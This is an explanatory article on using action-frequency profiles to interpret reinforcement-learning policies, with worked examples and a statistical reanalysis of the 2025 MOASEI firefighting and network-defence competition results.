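# Action profiles in reinforcement-learning competitions: what the frequency of each action says about a learned policy

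## What an action profile measures

In reinforcement learning, an action profile is the share of steps on which a policy chose each of its actions, counted over a stated set of episodes. A simulated firefighter that fought fires on 70% of its steps and did nothing on the rest has the profile "fight 70%, nothing 30%". (Game theorists use the term differently, for a list with one action per player.) Some competition organisers print these shares beside the scores, along with the shares of reference policies that never act or act at random. Readers want to know whether a score came from a policy that responds to its situation, repeats the same behaviour regardless of its situation, or exploits a loophole in the scoring rule. How well the shares can show this depends on what is counted.

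### Policies, episodes and returns

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from numerical rewards, mostly by trial and error. The program is called the agent, and it acts on an environment, which is usually a simulator. *EvoPolicyGym* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which language models write control programs, gives definitions that fit most competitions. The environment supplies an observation, and the policy, which is the agent's decision rule, turns that observation and anything it remembers into an action. The environment then returns a reward and the next observation, completing one step. An episode runs from a reset to an ending or a time limit, and its return is the sum of its rewards. A deterministic policy always chooses the same action given the same observation and memory, while a stochastic policy draws its action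 from a probability distribution.

Competitions usually rank policies by average return, but the General Video Game AI competition ranks entries by how often they win, then by score, then by game length (Perez-Liebana, Liu et al., 2018, *General Video Game AI*).

A competitor who trains on the episodes that decide the ranking can fit a policy only to those episodes. In the 2018 learning track of the same competition, a standard deep-learning agent scored 61.5 on a test level that closely resembled one of its training levels, but −1 and 0.3 on the other two test levels of that game. Organisers therefore evaluate on held-out episodes, with maps, random seeds or whole games not used in training. Patino, Redder and colleagues ran each policy 256 times across three held-out configurations for the 2025 MOASEI competition on firefighting and network defence. Their paper, *Inaugural MOASEI Competition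 at AAMAS'2025* (2025), is the source of the first published tables of action shares considered here. According to the winning entrant's account, *Off-Policy RL with Online Inference Tuning* (2026), robotics organisers in 2026 published the official seeds, forbade tuning on them, and re-ran the top entries on unpublished seeds before giving awards.

An action profile depends on the choice of episodes as much as a score does. *Results of the NeurIPS 2023 Neural MMO Competition on Multi-task Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a top score of 17.09 when each submitted policy controlled all 128 agents in a game world, and 25.21 when nine policies shared the world. When the score changes that much, the mix of actions is likely to change too.

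### From a count to a formula

The count itself is simple. If a policy chose action a on N(a) of T steps, then the share of that action is

p(a) = N(a) / T.

Most of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as a step and what counts as a choice. Evaluators of Atari game agents often insert a random number of no-ops after each reset to vary the starting position, up to 30 in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025). The policy doesn't choose these no-ops. In the video game competition above, the framework played the "nil" action whenever a planning agent took between 40 and 50 milliseconds to answer, so a slow agent's profile would differ between a log of requested actions and a log of executed ones. The simulator also records a forced no-op when an agent is absent, busy or out of options.

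When episodes differ in length, an action's overall frequency depends on how the episodes are combined. Suppose a firefighter fights on 5 of 10 steps in a short episode and on 9 of 90 in a long one. Pooling the steps gives 14 out of 100, or 14%, which describes a typical step. Averaging the two episode shares, 50% and 10%, gives 30%, which describes a typical episode. Both figures are legitimate, so a table should state which it contains.

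The same share has a second expression, which brings out what the count leaves behind. Write d(s) for the fraction of steps the agent spends in situation s, and π(a | s) for the probability that the policy picks action a there. Then

p(a) = Σₛ d(s) · π(a | s),

with the sum running over all situations. *Deep RL With Information Constrained Policies* (2020) defines the long-run version of this quantity and calls it the stationary distribution over actions.

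Each term in the sum is the frequency of one situation-action pair, and the full table of those frequencies is the policy's occupancy measure. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, 2026) restates two standard results for long-running problems. Dividing each entry by the total for its situation gives the policy's choice probabilities in the situations it visits. Multiplying each entry by its reward and adding up the results gives the average reward per step. *AutoQD* (2025) accordingly treats the occupancy measure as a complete description of a policy's behaviour. Many authors use a discounted version, which gives later steps less weight and which *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as a policy's "footprint". With a discount factor of 0.99, a step one hundred steps into the episode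 counts about 37% as much as the first. An action profile weights all steps equally, so it corresponds to the undiscounted table.

The action profile is calculated by adding up each action's entries in the occupancy measure over all situations. With 1,000 situations and 5 actions, this reduces 5,000 numbers to 5. The sum discards information about which actions the policy takes in which situations, and the return depends on that information.

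An action's share of the total can change because the policy chooses differently or because it encounters different situations. For example, a defender that restores a machine exactly when someone has broken into it will restore three times as often against an attacker who breaks in three times as often, even though its decision rule is the same.

### An example with intrusions

Suppose a defender protects a small computer network for an episode of 100 steps, and an intruder is present on 10 of them. On each step, the defender can Restore, which removes any intruder and carries a penalty of 1, or Wait, which carries no penalty. If the defender doesn't Restore during an intrusion, it receives a penalty of 10. Each intrusion lasts one step, and the defender's actions don't affect when the next one occurs.

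If the policy restores R times and h of those restores land on intrusions, the return is −R − 10 × (10 − h). Six policies give the following returns, averaged where the return depends on chance.

| Policy | Share of Restore | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Restore on exactly the 10 intrusion steps | 10% | −10 |
| Restore on a random 10% of steps | 10% | −100 |
| Restore on 10 quiet steps only | 10% | −110 |
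| Never restore | 0% | −100 |
| Choose between the two actions at random | 50% | −100 |
| Always restore | 100% | −100 |

The policies with a 10% share of Restore have identical profiles, but their returns range from −10 to −110. Never restoring, always restoring and tossing a coin have profiles that span the full range possible with two actions, yet all return −100. They tie only because of the penalties chosen. A Restore made without using observations lowers the return by 1 and has a one-in-ten chance of avoiding a penalty of 10, so it breaks even on average. If the penalty for an unanswered intrusion were 20, never restoring would return −200 and always restoring would still return −100. The spread at 10% has a more general cause, which is that the profile determines R but not h.

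The occupancy measure distinguishes two defenders that have the same action profile. If a defender restores on every intrusion and at no other time, 10% of all steps combine an intrusion with Restore and 90% combine quiet with Wait. If a defender restores on a random tenth of steps, the averages are 1% intrusion with Restore, 9% intrusion with Wait, 9% quiet with Restore and 81% quiet with Wait. Adding over the two situations gives 10% Restore in both cases. The conditional action frequency also distinguishes the defenders, and more simply. The share of Restore among intrusion steps is 100% for the first defender and 10% for the random one.

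A profile can still rule out good play here if the number of intrusions is known, though it cannot confirm good play. A defender that restores on only 2% of steps responds to at most two intrusions, so it cannot score better than −82, whatever its timing.

Information theory offers a single number for the missing link. The entropy of a profile, H(A), measures how varied the actions are, and it splits into two parts:

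H(A) = H(A | S) + I(A; S).

H(A | S) is the variety in actions that remains once the situation S is known, and the mutual information I(A; S) measures how much actions depend on the situation. *RAGEN-2* (2026) uses the same identity for language-model agents, to separate variety among responses to one prompt from dependence on the prompt. In the intrusion example, a 10% share of Restore has an entropy of 0.47 bits. This entropy is all I(A; S) for the defender that restores exactly when there is an intrusion, and all H(A | S) for the defender that restores at random 10% of the time.

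For a deterministic policy, the profile's entropy therefore equals the mutual information, and *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors* (2023) estimates it that way, from action frequencies over 50 episodes. This holds only if "situation" includes everything the policy conditions on. A defender that restores at every tenth tick of the clock is deterministic and has the same 0.47 bits of entropy, but its actions depend on the time rather than the intruder. A policy can also depend fully on the situation and still perform badly. A defender that restores on all 90 quiet steps and waits through all 10 intrusions has the same 0.47 bits of mutual information as the perfect one, but it scores −190, the worst possible return.

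Policies that depend more on the situation tend to perform better when a task demands it. In *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning*, Wu and Sims (2026) trained agents on two grid-navigation tasks with hazards and penalized mutual information between location and action. Each agent tracks how often it takes each action, in effect an action profile, and is penalized for departing from those frequencies. Across 50 random seeds per setting, policies that depended less on the agent's location earned lower returns. The action frequencies are a natural baseline because, as *Mutual-Information Regularization in Markov Decision Processes and Actor-Critic Learning* (2019) explains, no other distribution that ignores the situation is closer to the policy on average, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence.

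In *Tri-Info*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tracked the entropy of a robot's actions over a sliding window, along with measures of how the actions relate to observations and to each other. Entropy fell sharply when a robot froze and rose sharply when it drifted off erratically. By their account, entropy did neither when a robot went through the motions of carrying an object it had never grasped. Instead, the link between its actions and observed changes weakened, which a measure of spread alone would miss.

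### Reference policies

A return of −48 or a 60% share of doing nothing means little without a comparison, so organisers and researchers run a few simple policies through the same evaluation. A no-op policy does nothing at every step and shows what happens without the agent. A uniform random policy picks each valid action with equal probability and shows the return from undirected activity. A heuristic policy follows a short hand-written rule and shows how much of the score can be achieved without learning.

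*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) turned Atari 2600 games into reinforcement-learning tasks with 18 joystick actions and compared learning agents with three kinds of baseline. Random picked a random action on every frame. Const repeated one action for a whole episode. Perturb chose a fixed action with probability 0.95 and otherwise acted at random. There were 37 baseline agents, made up of one Random agent plus one Const and one Perturb agent per action. For Const and Perturb, the paper reported the best-scoring action in each game.

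The learning agents beat these baselines in 40 of 55 games. In Double Dunk, Journey Escape and Tennis, the best policy was to take no action, because not playing avoided losing points. In Tennis, doing nothing scored 0 and acting at random scored −24. In Freeway, a game about crossing a road, the best single action scored 21.0 and its perturbed version 22.5, while the best of five learning agents scored 19.1. One of the strongest Freeway policies in the table therefore had a profile with 100% on one action, which looks like a sign of a broken policy. These results are from 2012 and the learning agents were weak by later standards, but whatever their strength, the profile alone would not have shown how well the policy scored.

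Network defence researchers still work this way. In *FOE-Dreamer*, Du and Kiekintveld (2026) trained a defender on an emulated eight-host network and compared it with Sleep (their no-op policy), Random, and a rule-based heuristic that plants decoys and isolates any host that triggers one or raises a serious alert. They tested against two scripted attackers, a cautious one that withdraws at any sign of a decoy and an opportunistic one that tends to press on. Scores closer to zero are better.

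| Policy | Cautious attacker | Opportunistic attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep | −178 | −285 |
| Random | −152 | −242 |
| Heuristic | −138 | −88 |
| FOE-Dreamer (learned) | −48 | −38 |

Against the opportunistic attacker, the hand-written rule achieves most of the learned policy's improvement over doing nothing. Against the cautious attacker, the rule scores only 14 points higher than random activity, which is less than the standard deviation of either. The rule is therefore a weak baseline there, and the learned policy beats it by 90 points.

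Du and Kiekintveld describe Sleep as a lower bound, which is true in their results but not in general. The Atari games and the −190 defender show that an agent can score worse than one that does nothing. An agent can also score worse than one that acts at random. In the 2018 video game competition, the sample random agent outscored the winning submission on four of nine test levels, tied on three and lost on two. On a parking task in EvoPolicyGym, the language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote a control program that returned −53.4, while the random policy returned −47.4 on the same held-out cases.

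A random policy rarely takes every action equally often, so a high no-op rate in its action profile can be mistaken for passivity. Many simulators mask invalid actions, removing them from the list before the policy chooses. Suppose that a firefighter has no valid action except the no-op on 40% of steps, and can choose between the no-op and three fires on the other 60%. A uniform random policy then records a no-op on 0.40 + 0.60 × ¼ = 55% of steps. In the 2025 MOASEI results of Patino and colleagues, the random policy did nothing on 59.54% of steps in the first firefighting configuration and on 71.36% on average in network defence.

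Grouping actions into types also changes the profile, sometimes in the opposite direction. A defender with one no-op and three actions on each of ten hosts has 31 choices, so a policy that draws evenly from all of them does nothing on about 3% of steps. If it first draws one of the four types and then a host, it does nothing on 25% of steps. Du and Kiekintveld list five types of action, one of which, Deceive, has two variants. Their Random policy samples evenly over the types, which gives Deceive 20%. Counting the two variants separately and sampling evenly over the resulting six options would give it 33%. The right comparison for a learned policy's profile is therefore the random policy's profile, measured on the same episodes with the same grouping.

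An action's label can also mislead when the action has no effect. Bellemare and colleagues note that in Beam Rider the down action does nothing, and that the fire button has no effect while a shot is in flight. Two policies can therefore differ widely in how often they choose such actions and still play the same way.

### Distances between profiles, and their error

The simplest distance between two profiles p and q is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences:

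TV(p, q) = ½ Σₐ |p(a) − q(a)|.

It runs from 0 for identical profiles to 1 for profiles with no action in common, and it equals the share of steps that would have to move to other actions to turn one profile into the other. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each profile with their midpoint m = (p + q)/2:

JS(p, q) = ½ Σₐ p(a) log₂[p(a)/m(a)] + ½ Σₐ q(a) log₂[q(a)/m(a)].

It also runs from 0 to 1 when the logarithm has base 2. The two halves are Kullback–Leibler divergences to the midpoint. They use the midpoint because the divergence from an ordinary profile directly to that of the no-op policy is infinite, since the no-op policy gives zero probability to every action except no-op.

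The two distances can rank pairs of profiles differently. For a defender that restores on 10% of steps and one that restores on 30%, the total variation distance is ½(0.20 + 0.20) = 0.20, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, with midpoint 20% and 80%, is 0.047. If the second defender never restores, total variation falls to 0.10, but Jensen–Shannon rises slightly, to 0.052, because it gives extra weight to an action that only one policy uses. Total variation is easier to explain, and Jensen–Shannon is more sensitive to rare actions. Neither can detect differences between policies that the profile leaves out. The defender that restores on every intrusion and the one that restores on a random 10% of steps are at distance zero by both measures, even though their returns differ by 90 points.

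Treating steps as independent draws underestimates the sampling error in a measured profile. Suppose an evaluator runs 100 episodes of 100 steps. In half of them an attacker appears and the policy restores on 20 steps, and in the other half it never restores. The overall share is 10%. If the 10,000 steps were independent, the standard error would be √(0.1 × 0.9 / 10,000), or 0.3 percentage points. But the steps within an episode share an attacker, a map and a history, so the standard error should be calculated from each episode's share, which is either 20% or 0%. These shares have a standard deviation of 10 points, so the standard error over 100 episodes is 1 point, more than three times as large. If a policy picks one action at the start and repeats it to the end, an episode of 100 steps gives no more information about the profile than a single step.

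The remedy is to treat the episode as the unit. An evaluator can compute an action's share in each episode and take the standard error of their mean, or use the bootstrap, which draws whole episodes with replacement many times and recomputes the profile each time. The bootstrap also handles shares pooled across episodes of unequal length. Several agents acting in the same episode do not count as independent samples, because they share its circumstances. When two policies face the same seeds, comparing them episode by episode removes the variation that the seeds cause in both.

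Sampling noise makes the measured distance between two action profiles positive even when the true distance is zero. In the example just given, two batches of 100 episodes from the same policy would show an average total variation distance of about 0.011, and this figure tends to grow with the number of possible actions. A reported distance is evidence of a real difference only if it clearly exceeds the distance between two batches from one policy.

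For a claim about a training method rather than one finished policy, the unit of analysis is the training run. *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026), a paper on assigning credit to earlier actions, evaluates 100 episodes at each of the last 25 training epochs for three random seeds. It reduces those 7,500 episodes per method to three averages, one per seed, and reports the spread among them.

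## Firefighting and network defence in the 2025 MOASEI competition

The Methods for Open Agent Systems Evaluation Initiative (MOASEI) held its first competition in May 2025 at AAMAS, a conference on multi-agent systems. The organisers wanted to know how teams of agents cope when the team and its tasks keep changing. Firefighters run out of suppressant and drop out until they refill, new fires start while old ones burn, and network defenders lose their connection and return later. Eleven teams registered and four submitted policies, three for the firefighting track and one for network defence. The ride-sharing track had no entries that year but received the only entry in the 2026 competition.

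Each track had its own three held-out configurations, and Patino and colleagues fixed the random seeds for the 256 runs of each policy. They compared average returns with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether the differences between paired runs consistently lean one way, and set the significance threshold at p < 0.05. According to MOASEI's web page *About the Competition*, points would go to returns and to task measures such as the number of fires put out or the time each part of the network stayed free of attackers. Action shares were not listed, so entrants had no reason to shape their action profiles, which makes the published shares easier to trust as a description of behaviour.

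### Rules and results of the firefighting track

Each firefighter has a position on a grid. On every step it either fights one fire within range or does nothing. The team earns 2ᵏ points for putting out a fire that needs k agents, so a one-agent fire is worth 2 points and a three-agent fire is worth 8. The team loses 1 point for every fire that burns out, no matter how long they fought it.

The no-op, or "doing nothing", also refills an agent's tank, according to *Source code for free_range_zoo.envs.wildfire.env.wildfire* from OASYS-MAS, the project behind the competition's free-range-zoo simulators. Some no-ops are therefore resupply. Others are forced, because an agent with an empty tank or no fire in range has no other valid action.

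The organisers ran four reference policies: the no-op policy, the uniform random policy, and two heuristics, "smallest" and "largest", named after the fire each one fights. These heuristics appear to be the same as the "weakest" and "strongest" rules in the simulator's documentation. According to OASYS-MAS's *Baselines*, "weakest" fights the fires closest to being put out, because putting fires out earns rewards, while "strongest" fights the fires closest to burning out.

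Three teams entered. BIT Student had a large language model (LLM) repeatedly revise a starting policy using feedback from earlier episodes. Markov Mayhem, from the University of Utah, trained a graph neural network, which works on the relations between agents and fires. The University of Tehran trained a convolutional network, a type first developed for images. The table gives each policy's average return and the share of steps on which its agents fought fires. The remaining steps were no-ops.

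| Policy | WS1 return | WS1 Fight | WS2 return | WS2 Fight | WS3 return | WS3 Fight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-op | −2.54 | 0% | −4.20 | 0% | −6.00 | 0% |
| Random | −1.23 | 40.46% | −2.38 | 40.31% | −4.27 | 25.91% |
| Smallest | 5.23 | 71.44% | 6.46 | 72.01% | −0.34 | 45.68% |
| Largest | 4.52 | 48.63% | 3.26 | 69.10% | −2.80 | 65.98% |
| BIT Student (LLM) | 3.75 | 36.63% | 3.97 | 62.82% | crash | crash |
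| Markov Mayhem (graph network) | 5.18 | 71.24% | 6.48 | 72.21% | −0.30 | 47.20% |
| Tehran (convolutional network) | 5.27 | 72.48% | 6.53 | 69.39% | −0.39 | 47.16% |

The three configurations, WS1, WS2 and WS3, increase in difficulty. In the versions that entrants could train on, WS1 and WS2 started with two medium fires, and new fires appeared slowly in WS1 and quickly in WS2. WS3 started with four fires and no firefighters present. The held-out versions may differ in detail, but the no-op policy's returns worsen in the same order. That policy never puts out a fire, so its return is minus the number of fires that burned out, which was about 2.5 per run in WS1, 4.2 in WS2 and 6 in WS3.

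The organisers also printed a margin after each figure, up to about 0.25 points for returns and mostly "±0.01%" for action shares. The ±0.01% can't be right as printed. Even if every step were an independent draw, estimating a 40% share with a standard error of 0.01 percentage points would take about 24 million steps, or 94,000 in each of 256 runs. The margin is probably 0.01 as a proportion, which is one percentage point. If so, a gap of one or two points between two policies' Fight shares may be noise.

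### Does fighting more earn more?

Patino and colleagues concluded that "more active policies tended to achieve higher episodic rewards" at every level of openness. They named the "largest" policy as an exception, which they attributed to inefficient use of resources. Spearman's rank correlation between the policies' Fight share and return gives some support to the general claim. It is 0.96 in WS1, 0.86 in WS2 and 0.60 in WS3, where 1 means the two rankings agree completely and −1 means one reverses the other.

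But much of the correlation between Fight share and return comes from the no-op and random policies. They have the two lowest returns in every configuration, and the no-op policy has the lowest Fight share by definition. Among the policies that choose their fires on purpose, the correlations are 1.0, 0.6 and −0.4. These figures are rough, because each is based on only four or five policies, three of which are too close in return to rank with any confidence, but they show no clear general relation between activity and return.

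WS3 most clearly shows that fighting more often doesn't always bring a higher return. The "largest" policy fought on 65.98% of steps, far more than any other policy, and had a return of −2.80. The "smallest" policy fought on 45.68% of steps and had a return of −0.34. The two learned policies fought about as often as "smallest" and had about the same return as it did.

In WS1, by contrast, BIT Student's policy fought slightly less often than the random policy (36.63% of steps against 40.46%) but had a higher return (3.75 against −1.23). Random fighting raised the return by 1.31 points over no fighting, and BIT Student's policy raised it by another 4.98. In this configuration, choosing when and where to fight added nearly four times as much to the return as undirected fighting did.

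The reward rule makes this unsurprising. Suppose three equal fires each need three more steps of suppression and will burn out in three steps unless extinguished. An agent that fights on 100% of steps puts out one fire if it spends all three steps there, but loses all three fires if it spends one step on each.

Fight shares are also a problematic measure of activity, in the sense of willingness to fight. In the walkthrough of the "strongest" rule in OASYS-MAS's *Basic Usage*, the agent does nothing only when it has no suppressant or no fire to fight. If both of the competition's heuristics work this way, each fights whenever it can. In the sum over situations from the previous section, the probability of fighting is then 1 where fighting is possible and 0 elsewhere, so the Fight share is the fraction of steps on which the agent could fight.

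"Smallest" then had the chance to fight on 71% of steps in WS1, compared with 49% for "largest". In WS3 the order reversed, with 46% for "smallest" and 66% for "largest". The tank limits how often an agent can fight. If a full tank lasted four steps and refilling took two, no policy could keep its Fight share above 67% for long. The supply of fires is also a limit, because an agent has nothing left to fight once it has put out every fire in range or let them all burn out. This may be why the better policies in WS3 look less active than "largest", though the shares alone can't confirm it.

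Over the three configurations together, "smallest" had a return of 11.35 and "largest" 4.98. If both fight whenever they can, the difference must come from which fires they choose. The action table can't show that choice because it counts an attack on any fire as the same action. The organisers could have tested their claim about activity more directly with a conditional action frequency, which measures how often an agent chose Fight when it had suppressant and a fire in range. This would distinguish a policy that declined to fight, as BIT Student's may have, from one that seldom had the opportunity.

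### Early endings and a misprinted average

The simulator stops as soon as no fires remain, which changes the number of steps the Fight count is divided by. An agent that fights on 7 of its first 10 steps and puts out the last fire on the tenth has a Fight share of 70%. If the simulator had kept running to step 50, the last 40 steps would all have been forced no-ops, and the agent's share would have been 14%. An agent that never puts out every fire and fights on 25 of 50 steps has a share of 50%, lower than the first agent's, although it fought on more than three times as many steps.

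An episode can end early in failure as well as success, because it also stops when the last fire burns out. An agent that fights on 7 of 10 steps and loses every fire also has a share of 70%. Patino and colleagues found no correlation between episode length and return, which makes sense if both successes and failures can end an episode early. Publishing the average number of Fight actions per episode beside the share would have let readers distinguish a policy that takes many Fight actions from one with short episodes.

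BIT Student's average in the organisers' table of Fight shares does not match its results for the individual configurations. Every other policy's average is the plain mean of its three configurations, allowing for rounding. BIT Student's policy crashed in WS3 and has no result there, so its average should cover only WS1 and WS2. The mean of those two shares, 36.63% and 62.82%, is 49.73%, but the table gives 54.95%.

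The printed average could come from pooling all steps from WS1 and WS2, if WS2 supplied 70% of them. The organisers may instead have included steps logged in WS3 before the crash, in which case the WS3 share would have to be 65.40%, close to that of "largest". The competition rules allowed a failed entry to be scored on what it had completed, but BIT Student's printed total return of 7.71 covers only the first two configurations. Either way, the printed average is not comparable with the rest of its column. It hides how little the entry fought fires in WS1, and so makes the link between activity and return look more consistent than it was.

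### Did the winners learn the "smallest" rule?

The organisers named Markov Mayhem and the University of Tehran joint winners. Neither beat the "smallest" heuristic by a significant margin, and their average returns are within 0.07 points of the heuristic's in every configuration. Their Fight shares are also close to the heuristic's. The largest gap is 2.6 percentage points, for Tehran in WS2, and Markov Mayhem is within 0.2 percentage points in both WS1 and WS2. Both networks may have learned the heuristic's one-line rule, but these similarities don't prove it.

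The WS2 figures show that an action profile alone is not enough to support that conclusion. Tehran fought on 69.39% of steps, so the heuristic with the nearest profile is "largest", at 69.10%, rather than "smallest", at 72.01%. But Tehran returned 6.53 and "largest" returned 3.26. The table has only two actions, so two policies can have nearly the same profile while fighting entirely different fires.

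Adding the returns helps to rule out "largest", but it doesn't establish that Tehran or Markov Mayhem follows "smallest", because two different ways of choosing fires can earn the same return. A state-by-state comparison would settle the matter. An evaluator would record the situations that arise when the learned policy plays and when "smallest" plays, since each may reach situations that the other avoids. The evaluator would then keep only those in which an agent has suppressant and at least two fires of different sizes in range. Other situations leave little or no room for the two policies to differ, so including them would inflate the agreement. For each remaining situation, the evaluator would compute the action that each policy would take and count how often the two match.

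The count also needs a baseline. With three fires in range, a policy that always fights a randomly chosen fire would match the "smallest" rule a third of the time, and one that always fights the largest would never match it. If Markov Mayhem's policy matched the rule in 98% of these situations, the simplest explanation would be that it had learned the rule or something equivalent. A 60% match would mean that it earned the same reward with a different strategy.

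An evaluator could test whether the network's departures from the rule help, hurt or make no difference, because the simulator can start from a supplied state with a chosen random seed. For each state where the network's action and the rule's action differ, the evaluator would run the simulator twice, once with each action, and let the same policy finish both runs. The evaluator would then average the difference in return over many seeds.

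A policy that coordinates should depart from the documentation's "weakest" rule, which takes no account of teammates, when, for example, a larger fire needs two agents or a teammate already has the smallest one under control. Patino and colleagues credited graph networks with better task selection and "emergent coordination", and reported that several teams trained models to predict what other agents intended to do. The networks may well coordinate in this way, but they ended level with the "weakest" rule, so the competition gives no evidence that coordination raised their returns. Raveendra, Heo and Lin, in *MOASEI AAMAS-2025 Competition*, published Markov Mayhem's training and evaluation code, so researchers have most of what they need to run the comparison for that entry.

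### Rules and results of the network defence track

In the second track, defenders protect a network of subnetworks against attackers who come and go. The versions released for training had three defenders, three attackers and four subnetworks. CS1 connected every subnetwork to every other, CS2 arranged them in a star and CS3 in a line. The held-out configurations kept these labels, though again they may differ in detail.

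A defender can move to a subnetwork, patch the one it is in, monitor all of them, or do nothing. Patching lowers a subnetwork's level of exploitation, and attacks raise it. Defenders see the condition of the subnetworks only after spending a step monitoring. On every step, each subnetwork contributes between −8 and 4 points depending on its condition, with more weight given to subnetworks that have more outgoing connections.

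The no-op and random policies are again the references. Both heuristics patch, but "patched" goes to the least exploited subnetwork and "exploited" to the most exploited one. Both re-check the network every three steps, according to the network defence edition of OASYS-MAS's *Baselines*. The only entry, Zana Cyber, chose its actions with a weighted scoring formula. The table below averages each policy's action shares over the three configurations, because the shares vary by only about 0.2 percentage points between them.

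| Policy | CS1 return | CS2 return | CS3 return | Move | No-op | Patch | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-op | 282.56 | 154.30 | 131.41 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Random | 406.83 | 144.64 | 168.70 | 24.55% | 71.36% | 1.13% | 2.96% |
| Patched | 680.41 | 353.91 | 340.04 | 22.18% | 68.40% | 6.60% | 2.82% |
| Exploited | 605.30 | 241.08 | 347.99 | 22.02% | 68.47% | 6.67% | 2.84% |
| Zana Cyber | 743.65 | 386.37 | 386.34 | 19.79% | 68.49% | 3.86% | 7.85% |

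The simulator probably forced the defenders to idle as often as they did. Even the winner did nothing on more than two thirds of its steps, almost the same share as both heuristics. Three policies with different rules for choosing actions are unlikely to have chosen to idle equally often.

### Estimating the forced no-ops

Patino and colleagues did not separate forced no-ops from chosen ones, but simple arithmetic on their figures gives an estimate. Whenever a defender is connected, doing nothing is one option and monitoring is another, so the random policy, which draws evenly, should choose them about equally often over many steps. It monitored on 2.96% of steps. It should therefore have chosen to do nothing on about 2.96% as well. Its total no-op share was 71.36%, which leaves

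71.36% − 2.96% = 68.40%

as the estimated share of forced no-ops.

The other policies can be used to check the estimate from the random policy. "Patched", "exploited" and probably Zana Cyber would gain little by wasting a step when they are connected, so nearly all their no-ops should be forced. Their no-op shares average 68.40%, 68.47% and 68.49% respectively. The estimates for individual configurations are 68.52%, 68.28% and 68.39%, and in each configuration all three policies have no-op shares within about 0.2 points of the estimate.

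A comment in OASYS-MAS's *Source code for free_range_zoo.envs.cybersecurity.env.cybersecurity* states that an agent that is not present can only take the no-op, so its no-ops are forced. However, the simulator has a setting that leaves invalid actions on the list. With that setting on, the code builds the list of moves from all subnetworks whether or not the agent is connected. A random policy could "move" while absent, and the subtraction would no longer isolate forced no-ops.

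The random policy's action frequencies suggest that the setting was off. OASYS-MAS's *Specification* gives patching at the home node, where defenders wait outside the network, as the standard example of an invalid action. If the list had included Patch at the home node, the random policy would have patched as often as it monitored. It patched on 1.13% of steps and monitored on 2.96%, so the simulator must have left Patch off the list about 62% of the time that the defender was connected. This is what one would expect if absences were frequent, because disconnected defenders return to the home node and have to move out again before they can patch.

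The random policy's ratio of moves to monitoring, 8.3 to 1, fits less well. An even draw would produce that ratio with about eight destinations, but the training configurations had four subnetworks. Either the held-out networks were larger or the draw favoured moves in some way. In both cases the estimate still holds as long as doing nothing and monitoring were equally likely, and the agreement with the other three policies suggests that they were.

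Defenders probably could not have reduced their forced no-ops by playing better. The documentation lists fixed probabilities of leaving and returning for each agent, whereas MOASEI's competition page describes defenders going offline because infection disrupts their equipment, which would make absence partly a result of poor defence. The data fit the fixed probabilities better, because the random policy defended the network much worse than Zana Cyber did but had practically the same estimated forced share. If a connected defender leaves with probability l on each step and an absent one returns with probability r, its long-run share of absent steps is l / (l + r). A share of 68.4% means that leaving was about 2.2 times as likely as returning, for instance 50% against 23%.

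The same subtraction would not work for the firefighters because they have no second action that is always available alongside the no-op, as monitoring is for a connected defender. Their forced share also depends on how they play, since fighting fires empties the tank and a fire that has been put out can no longer be fought. An estimate from the random policy would therefore not apply to firefighters following any other policy.

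### What the defenders did when they could act

Defenders were forced to take a no-op on 68.40% of steps and had a choice on the other 31.60%. Subtracting the forced no-ops and dividing each action's remaining share by 0.316 gives the profile over the steps where they had a choice.

| Policy | Move | Chosen no-op | Patch | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 77.7% | 9.4% | 3.6% | 9.4% |
| Patched | 70.2% | 0.0% | 20.9% | 8.9% |
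| Exploited | 69.7% | 0.2% | 21.1% | 9.0% |
| Zana Cyber | 62.6% | 0.3% | 12.2% | 24.8% |

Zana Cyber no longer looks passive when forced no-ops are excluded. It acted on practically every step where it had a choice and monitored on a quarter of those steps, compared with 7.85% in the raw table. Forced no-ops also shrink the measured differences between policies. The total variation distance between Zana Cyber and "patched" is 0.05 over all steps and 0.16 over the steps with a choice.

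Every policy with a plan spent 60 to 70% of its available steps on movement, more than on any other action. This probably also reflects the disconnections, because each return starts with a trip from the home node. Disconnections may also explain why both heuristics monitored on only 9% of their available steps, when re-checking the network every three steps might be expected to take about a third. Defenders may often have lost their connection before the next check.

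Even with the forced no-ops removed, activity doesn't track return. The random defender was active on about 91% of the steps where it had a choice, but it returned 720 over the three configurations, much closer to the no-op policy's 568 than to Zana Cyber's 1,516. Patino and colleagues observed that among the reference policies more patching went with more reward, but this trend mostly reflects the difference between the two policies that patch on purpose and the two that don't. The two heuristics, "patched" and "exploited", patched almost equally often but returned 354 and 241 in CS2. As with the fires, the choice of target matters, and the table doesn't record it.

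### How efficient was Zana Cyber?

Zana Cyber had the highest average return in all three configurations. It patched on 3.86% of steps, 42% less often than "patched" (6.60%), and monitored 2.8 times as often. The organisers concluded that it was "more efficient in its application of patch actions" because it spent more time gathering accurate observations. Patino, Billings and colleagues (2026) again described it as earning strong rewards with fewer patches and more monitoring in *Second MOASEI Competition at AAMAS'2026*.

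The behavioural part of this claim is well supported, because the differences in patching and monitoring are large compared with the other variation in the table and appear in every configuration.

The reward part is weaker, since the organisers found no significant difference between Zana Cyber and either heuristic. If their printed margins are standard errors, Zana Cyber's lead over "patched" is 63 ± 62 in CS1, 32 ± 31 in CS2 and 46 ± 29 in CS3. The three leads add up to 142 ± 75, or 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold. That is suggestive, and a larger evaluation could well have confirmed the lead. It is harder to explain why the organisers found no significant difference from "exploited" in CS2, where Zana Cyber led it by 145 points, more than four times the combined margin. They may have worded their summary too broadly, or the margins may measure something other than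 standard errors.

The figures support the conclusion that Zana Cyber patched much less with no sign of a loss, and perhaps with a gain. They don't establish that it did equally well, because a non-significant difference doesn't show that two policies are equal.

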